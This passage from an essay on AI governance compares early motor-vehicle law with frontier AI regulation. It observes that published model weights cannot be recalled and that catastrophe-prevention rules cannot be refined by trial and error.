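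Motor law also had to reach millions of drivers, most of them unobserved. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a regulator can visit all of them. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights because, unlike cars at Graubünden's cantonal border, files that people around the world have already copied cannot be stopped by a government.

The biggest difference may be how easily lawmakers can correct a mistake. Britain could drop its general speed limit, watch the annual casualty totals and bring in a better limit four years later. Nobody can responsibly experiment this way with a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the first bad result might be the catastrophe itself.
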